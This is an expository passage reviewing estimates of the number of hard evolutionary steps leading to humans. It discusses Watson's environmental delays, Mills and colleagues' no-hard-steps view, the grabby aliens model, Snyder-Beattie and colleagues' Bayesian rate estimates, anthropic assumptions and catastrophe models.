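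Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, agrees that life transformed the atmosphere but argues that this took a very long time. Traces of oxygen appear in rocks up to 2.9 billion years old, but oxygen became a lasting part of the atmosphere only about 2.45 billion years ago. Until then, surface minerals and gases such as methane consumed it as fast as cyanobacteria could make it. A second delay, of at least a billion years, followed the origin of eukaryotes. On Watson's account, they slowly diversified into algae and fungi, which spread over the land and sped up the weathering of rock. This drew down carbon dioxide and set off global glaciations, after which large animals appeared. He acknowledges that the cause of the glaciations is disputed and that the break-up of a supercontinent could also explain them.

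Watson added such delays to the model as periods during which the next step cannot happen. If they total Δ, the last of n hard steps comes on average at

(nτ + Δ)/(n + 1).

To see why, cut the delays out of the window. The steps then share a length of τ − Δ, and the last one falls on average n/(n + 1) of the way through it. Putting the delays back adds Δ to its date. In terms of the elapsed time E and the remaining time R, the best estimate becomes

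n = (E − Δ)/R.

Watson assumed that humans appeared 80 per cent of the way through a 5.7 Gyr window. Without delays, the estimated number of hard steps is n = 4.56/1.14 = 4. With delays of 1.5 Gyr, n = (4.56 − 1.5)/1.14 ≈ 2.7, or between two and three. One of these steps is the origin of humans, and he proposes oxygen-producing photosynthesis and eukaryotes as the others. Combining the same delays with the longest of the newer climate estimates, which leaves plants another 1.86 Gyr, gives about 1.6, in line with the one or two steps of Carter's original argument.

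The size of the reduction depends on how much of the wait was environmental delay. The fossil record doesn't show what caused the billion-year gap before large animals appeared. If large animals were a hard step, the gap could be the wait for that step, and subtracting it would be wrong. Watson leaves animals out because complex multicellular life evolved several times among eukaryotes. But he also mentions an argument that the animal version was especially hard, since it requires dozens of cell types to stop reproducing on their own.

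### No hard steps at all

Mills and colleagues go further and propose that every step was easy once the environment allowed it. People can live permanently only where oxygen is above roughly 53 to 59 per cent of its present level. The atmosphere has reliably held that much oxygen for only about 0.4 Gyr, or 9 per cent of Earth's history. Fire needs still more oxygen, about 88 per cent of the present level, so an industrial civilisation could not have arisen much earlier either.

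Oxygen explains the earlier steps less well. Estimates of how much oxygen the first animals needed range from 0.1 to 1 per cent of the present level, and the air may have contained that much hundreds of millions of years before animals appeared. The origin of life and photosynthesis both came before there was any oxygen in the air, so a rise in oxygen cannot explain their timing. Mills and colleagues suggest that the oceans may have had to cool below about 70 °C before photosynthesis could evolve, but in many climate models they were already much cooler.

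They must also explain why each step seems to have happened only once, since uniqueness is the usual evidence that a step was improbable. A step may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. Their best example is *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired photosynthetic organelles by absorbing a cyanobacterium some 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists had long thought this happened only once, when the ancestors of plants and algae absorbed a different cyanobacterium more than a billion years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out in the Precambrian, nobody today would know that the step had happened twice.

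The first lineage to succeed may also have prevented any others from doing so, in which case a step could be easy and still have happened only once. The first living things may have eaten or outcompeted any that arose later, and cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which would destroy the chemistry from which life first arose.

These arguments weaken the inference that a step was improbable because it happened only once, but they do not show that any particular step was easy. *Paulinella* is evidence that organelles can evolve repeatedly, not that photosynthesis itself or eukaryotic cells can. The environmental explanation also requires the environment to change predictably. Mills and colleagues concede that if the rise of oxygen was itself unlikely, there would still be hard steps, though geological ones, and they do not claim to have refuted Carter's model.

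In a blog post replying to this argument, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson granted that any single step might have happened only once conditions were right, but objected that this doesn't explain why the steps are evenly spaced. He argued that it would also be a remarkable coincidence for the typical gap between steps to be about as long as the time Earth has left. And if every step up to humans is easy, something else, such as a very large obstacle still ahead of us, must explain why we see no other civilisations.

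The spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Mills and colleagues calculate that their five candidate steps are 0.84 Gyr apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 Gyr. For five random hard steps in a 5.5 Gyr window, the standard deviation of each gap would be about 0.8 Gyr. The observed gaps are more regular than hard steps would normally produce, probably partly because people chose well-spaced candidates. The match between the typical gap and the remaining time is harder to dismiss if 1 Gyr remains, but if nearly 2 Gyr remain, the gap is less than half as long.

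### What exoplanet atmospheres could show

Both sides make predictions about planets around other stars. If there are no hard steps, Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common among Earth-like planets, with more oxygen on older planets, and signs of technology to be common on those that are old enough. Watson thinks astronomers may find atmospheres like that of the Archaean Earth if life starts easily, but will almost certainly not find any like the one Earth has had for the past 2 Gyr, because oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a good candidate for a hard step.

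Oxygen alone would not be conclusive, because it can also accumulate on a planet when sunlight splits water and the hydrogen escapes to space. Watson therefore recommends looking for oxygen together with methane. The two gases react with each other, so finding both would mean something keeps replenishing them.

He suggests that such a discovery might refute the hard-steps model, but Carter's earlier version of the test was narrower and more accurate. Widespread photosynthesis would count against the five-step and six-step scenarios, which both include cyanobacteria, and favour the two-step scenario, in which the first hard step is the origin of eukaryotes. A failure to find oxygen would also be ambiguous because, as Mills and colleagues point out, oxygen might never build up on a planet with a different mass or composition, however easily photosynthesis evolved.

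Carter doubted that telescopes could show whether there were five hard steps or six. If life begins easily but photosynthesis is hard to evolve, most planets with life would have only primitive organisms, which would soon exhaust their resources and leave little trace in the atmosphere. He thought exploring Mars was more likely to settle the question.

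## How the grabby aliens model and Snyder-Beattie et al. used the estimate

Two groups of researchers have used hard steps to estimate how rare other civilisations are. Hanson and colleagues cite Carter's 2008 paper as one of eleven works that together suggest roughly 3 to 9 steps, and then make their own estimate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention his figure of five or six but use only his model, choosing the steps in advance and estimating how improbable each one was.

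### Civilisations that set a deadline

About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some two thousand times longer. The chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available. If planets around long-lived stars are habitable, they should therefore produce nearly all intelligent life, most of it in the distant future. Yet humans appeared only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

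Hanson and colleagues explain this with what they call grabby civilisations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent civilisations like ours from arising there. If grabby civilisations soon fill the universe, they set a deadline, and any civilisation that sees empty space around it must have appeared before then.

To simulate this, Hanson and colleagues place possible civilisations at random points in space and give them random starting dates, with the chance of having started by time t growing as tⁿ. They then delete any civilisation that would start somewhere an earlier one has already reached, and the rest expand until they meet.

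The model has three parameters: the power n, a timescale that sets how often grabby civilisations start, and the speed at which they expand. Hanson and colleagues estimate the timescale by treating today's date as a typical starting date. If humans ever become grabby, they expect it to happen within about 10 million years, which is negligible here. The speed estimate depends on the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. Slow expanders would fill large parts of our sky, while fast ones arrive soon after their light, so few observers see them coming. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and could meet our descendants in 0.2 to 2 Gyr.

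A higher n bunches the starting dates together, so each civilisation gets fewer galaxies and meets its neighbours sooner. The middle half of the estimates for the first meeting runs from 0.5 to 2.2 Gyr with n = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, and from 0.2 to 0.9 Gyr with n = 12 and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light.

The power also affects the search for quiet civilisations, which never expand. With n = 6, we should expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy only if quiet civilisations outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. For us to expect one to be active there now, the ratio must exceed ten million to one, even if each quiet civilisation lasts a million years. Higher powers usually lower these ratios.

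### How Hanson and colleagues arrived at six

To estimate the number of hard steps, Hanson and colleagues assume a habitable window of 5.4 Gyr and use two durations from Earth's history. By equal spacing, each should average 5.4/(n + 1) Gyr. The 1.1 Gyr that they assume remain give

n = 5.4/1.1 − 1 ≈ 3.9,

and the 0.4 Gyr that life took to appear give

n = 5.4/0.4 − 1 = 12.5.

They take 6 as a cautious middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

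The second figure is much weaker than the first. It assumes that the origin of life was a hard step, and it ranges from 5.7 to 26 depending on when life began. Even with only four hard steps, the first step would occur within 0.4 Gyr about a quarter of the time.

If 1.86 Gyr remain, as in the longest estimate by Graham and colleagues, the window grows to 6.16 Gyr. The first duration then gives 2.3 steps, below the plausible range, instead of 3.9. But the second gives 14.4 instead of 12.5, because 0.4 Gyr is a smaller share of the window.

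A better way to combine the durations is to ask which n makes both dates most likely. The first step comes at 0.4 Gyr and the last at 4.3 Gyr, so the other n − 2 must fall in the 3.9 Gyr between them. The likelihood is

n(n − 1) × 3.9^(n − 2) / τⁿ.

In the original window, seven steps fit best and six fit almost as well, which supports the choice of 6. In the longer window, five fit best, with four and six only about 5 per cent less likely. The newer climate estimates therefore lower the count by only one or two if the origin of life was hard. If the origin of life was easy, its early date provides no evidence about n, and the estimate falls to 2.3.

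### Why a galaxy needs a different power

The grabby aliens model covers large volumes of space, where the chance of intelligence grows both because existing planets get older and because new habitable planets keep forming. The power used in the model therefore differs from the number of hard steps on Earth.

In the main case that Hanson and colleagues consider, the formation rate of stars with habitable planets at first grows as the cube of time. A planet that formed at time b completes its n hard steps at a rate proportional to (t − b)^(n − 1). Summed over all planets, the rate is proportional to t^(n + 3), so the chance that intelligence has appeared by time t grows as t^(n + 4). Two hard steps per planet could produce a power of six for a galaxy. This is an upper limit, because star formation later slows and planets stop being habitable. The power for a galaxy is still higher than for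 a planet unless planets are very short-lived.

The expansion of the universe has a similar effect. In coordinates that expand with space, a power of n becomes n/(1 − m) if distances grow as time to the power m. Hanson and colleagues mostly use m = 2/3, which triples the power. But m = 0.9 fits the universe's actual expansion better and multiplies the power by ten, so they understate the effective power by a factor of about three.

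Among other possible corrections, delays on Earth would lower the count of hard steps, while hard steps before Earth formed, or between humans and a grabby civilisation, would raise it. The power in the model could therefore still be six even if fewer than six hard steps occurred on Earth.

### How early humans are

The number of steps per planet matters more for the claim that humans are early. The table uses Hanson and colleagues' formula and their main assumptions about star formation to show what share of all advanced life would appear before today if no civilisation stopped others from arising.

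| Hard steps per planet | Planets habitable for up to 10 Gyr | Up to 20 Gyr | Up to 50 Gyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 15% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

Hanson and colleagues overstate their result when they claim in their abstract that over 99 per cent of advanced life appears after today unless n is below 3 and planets stay habitable for less than 50 Gyr. The claim holds in the table for three or more steps with a 50 Gyr limit on habitability, but with six steps and a 10 Gyr limit, only 91 per cent appears later.

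With only two hard steps, humans are not unusually early if planets stay habitable for at most 10 billion years. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans are among the first 1 per cent even with a single hard step, unless larger stars are much more likely to have habitable planets. Whether humans are early therefore depends mostly on how habitable the planets of small, long-lived stars are.

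Snyder-Beattie and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same puzzle. A typical red dwarf, the smallest kind of star, lasts about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. Two hard steps are therefore 200² = 40,000 times as likely to be completed on a planet orbiting a red dwarf, and four are 1.6 billion times as likely. Since we do not orbit a red dwarf, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes these planets less habitable than Earth by a factor of more than 10,000.

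Hanson and colleagues reply that arguments against life around red dwarfs assume it must follow a path like Earth's. Ocean worlds, for example, would avoid most of the proposed problems. Better climate models could help settle whether red dwarf planets are habitable. If they are, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' prediction fails, and the case for a deadline becomes stronger.

The idea that expanding civilisations could fill the universe does not depend on hard steps. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) notes that Mills and colleagues have challenged the hard-steps assumption behind the grabby aliens model. He replaces that assumption with a constant rate at which galaxies produce expanding civilisations or machines. If these civilisations or machines spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and the first could start 4.5 Gyr after the Big Bang, half the universe would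 be full today if one galaxy in a million had produced them. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. This model avoids the dispute over n, but it doesn't show that humans are early.

### Estimating the rates instead of the number

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fix the number of steps and ask how hard each one was, whereas Carter assumed that each step was hard and asked how many there were. They consider up to four transitions, which their main example dates to 3.8 billion years ago (the origin of life), 1.8 billion years ago (eukaryotes), 1.2 billion years ago (sexual reproduction) and today (intelligence). The example assumes that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will stop being habitable 1 billion years from now.

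Snyder-Beattie et al. begin with a log-uniform prior for each transition's average wait, a, from 10⁻¹⁴ Gyr (about five minutes) to 10¹⁰ Gyr. Log-uniform means that every power of ten in this range is equally plausible. The prior is meant to express ignorance of even the rough size of a. It also gives the same result whether a transition is described by its average wait or its rate.

They then update the prior on the dates. If a transition has an average wait of a, the probability density for it to take a time t is

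(1/a) × e^(−t/a).

Multiplying these densities gives the likelihood of Earth's history. But observers can only exist where every transition happened in time, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divide this likelihood by the chance of completing them all within the window.

This correction matters because when all the average waits are long, they cancel out of the likelihood, as they do in Carter's model, leaving n!/τⁿ. The dates therefore fit an average wait of a million Gyr just as well as one of a thousand. Very short waits fit badly, because a transition that takes 0.1 Gyr on average has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of taking longer than 1 Gyr.

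The table shows how much weight Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give to the possibility that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of completing all the transitions. The prior weight is from before they consider the dates, and the posterior weight is from afterwards. The last two columns are new calculations.

| Transitions | Prior, published | Posterior, published | Prior, recalculated | Posterior, recalculated |
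|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 48% | 7% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 33% | 0.8% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 22% | 0.1% |

The recalculation is needed because the published figures contradict the stated prior. If no average wait exceeds 10¹⁰ Gyr, the chance of completing two transitions in 5.2 Gyr is at least

5.2²/(2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Yet the published table puts about a third of the posterior weight on chances below 10⁻²⁴. The numbers make sense if the thresholds labelled 10⁻², 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²⁴ are e⁻², e⁻¹² and e⁻²⁴, where e is about 2.718. The threshold labelled 10⁻² would then be 13.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

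The main conclusion holds after this correction. With two transitions, more than 90 per cent of the posterior weight falls on chances below 1 per cent, and with three or four, more than 99 per cent does. The correction does overturn the paper's most extreme figures. With three transitions, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put over 90 per cent of the weight on chances below one in a trillion. The corrected share is a little under 60 per cent, and with two transitions it is about 20 per cent.

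### What would change the result

The dates fit long waits and extremely long ones equally well, so the result depends heavily on the upper limit the prior sets on those waits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend a high limit on the grounds that some transitions may have needed a rare combination of many parts. If a transition needs N parts, each with two possible forms, the chance of hitting the right combination at random falls as 2^(−N).

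They also calculate how low the limit must be before intelligent life starts to look likely. For three transitions, they find that a limit of about 250 Gyr puts a tenth of the posterior weight on chances above 1 per cent, and they consider such low limits unrealistic. This calculation seems to have the same labelling error. With a true threshold of 1 per cent, the limit is roughly 10,000 Gyr, which is still a strong assumption but much less restrictive than the published figure.

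New evidence could matter more than the prior. A second, independent instance of a transition would rule out extremely long average waits for it, as the forty or more separate origins of multicellular life already do. Finding that a transition happened earlier would usually not rule them out. Even if eukaryotes appeared 3 Gya, their average wait could still be more than 1,000 Gyr. However, finding that life began within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would show that its origin is not extremely rare.

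Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether a late rise in oxygen could explain the delays. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until 0.8 Gya, when oxygen was high enough, and that intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared 0.34 Gya. Under these assumptions, both transitions happened soon after they became possible, which makes short average waits more plausible. But very long waits still fit, and the team reports that over 60 per cent of the weight falls on chances below one in a trillion. With the stated prior, the share should be less than 30 per cent, so late oxygen weakens the case for extreme rarity more than the team suggests.

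### The self-indication assumption

The calculation so far does not use our existence as evidence about how common intelligent life is. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Suppose one possible universe contains 10 civilisations like ours and another contains 10 billion. If the two are otherwise equally plausible, we are a billion times more likely to be in the second.

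This reverses the result. Slow transitions produce few observers, so each set of average waits must be weighted by its chance of producing intelligence in time. This weighting cancels the selection correction, which divided by the same chance, so long waits no longer fit as well as moderate ones. For a transition that took 1 Gyr, the probability that its average wait exceeds 100 Gyr falls to about 1 per cent.

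Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not decide whether the assumption is right, a question they consider poorly understood and beyond the scope of their paper, but they point out that it has strange consequences. It practically guarantees that the universe is enormous or infinite, whatever astronomers observe. It also favours any bizarre theory with enough observers, such as one in which every planet has a vast number of copies on "other planes". These are serious objections, but they do not show that our existence carries no information, and philosophers have not settled the question.

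The choice of assumption also affects the results of the grabby aliens model. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* compares the self-indication assumption with the self-sampling assumption, under which we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption. In the replication, the self-indication assumption makes it almost certain that many grabby civilisations will arise in the part of the universe our descendants could affect. The self-sampling assumption makes it about 85 per cent likely that none will, contrary to what Hanson and colleagues found. But that result also depends on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, and it reverses if they certainly can.

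Expanding civilisations also limit how far the self-indication assumption favours easy evolution. If they appear too often, they fill the universe and leave no room for observers like us. Kipping calculates that, if observers and expanding civilisations become more common together, the number of observers today is highest when these civilisations fill about 63 per cent of the universe. On this view, intelligence would be much more common than Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude, but not as common as it could be.

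### Catastrophes that hide steps

All these estimates assume that a completed step is permanent. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) models catastrophes that can undo steps, and finds that counts like Carter's could then be too low.

One version of their model has six hard steps, each with an average wait a thousand times longer than the habitable window. Until the third step is complete, any catastrophe returns life to the beginning. If catastrophes strike about 100 times per window, the first step can still happen at any time, but the second and third must follow before another catastrophe. On the rare planets that succeed, the first three steps therefore happen almost together, while the remaining three are evenly spaced as usual.

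Observers on such a planet would see four evenly spaced events and about a fifth of the window remaining. If they divided the elapsed time by the remaining time, they would infer four hard steps when there were six. This also weakens the argument that several early transitions cannot all have been hard because they happened close together.

Later steps can cluster too if complex life is more vulnerable than simple life. A catastrophe that kills every large-brained animal may spare other land vertebrates, and one that kills all land vertebrates may spare life in the sea. Each advance faces more frequent threats than the last, so the steps come at shorter and shorter intervals. Earlier models allowed at most one or two hard steps in the past 500 million years. Increasing vulnerability could allow more, although rapid change in that period would also fit easy steps.

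Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall do not think that catastrophes can fully replace hard steps. They simulated five easy steps, which would produce intelligence on 97 per cent of planets if nothing interrupted them, and added catastrophes that became rarer over time. In the simulation, the steps that catastrophes could undo came late and the others came early. On Earth, eukaryotes took more than a billion years to appear, even though they evolved in the oceans, where gamma-ray bursts would have done much less damage than on land.
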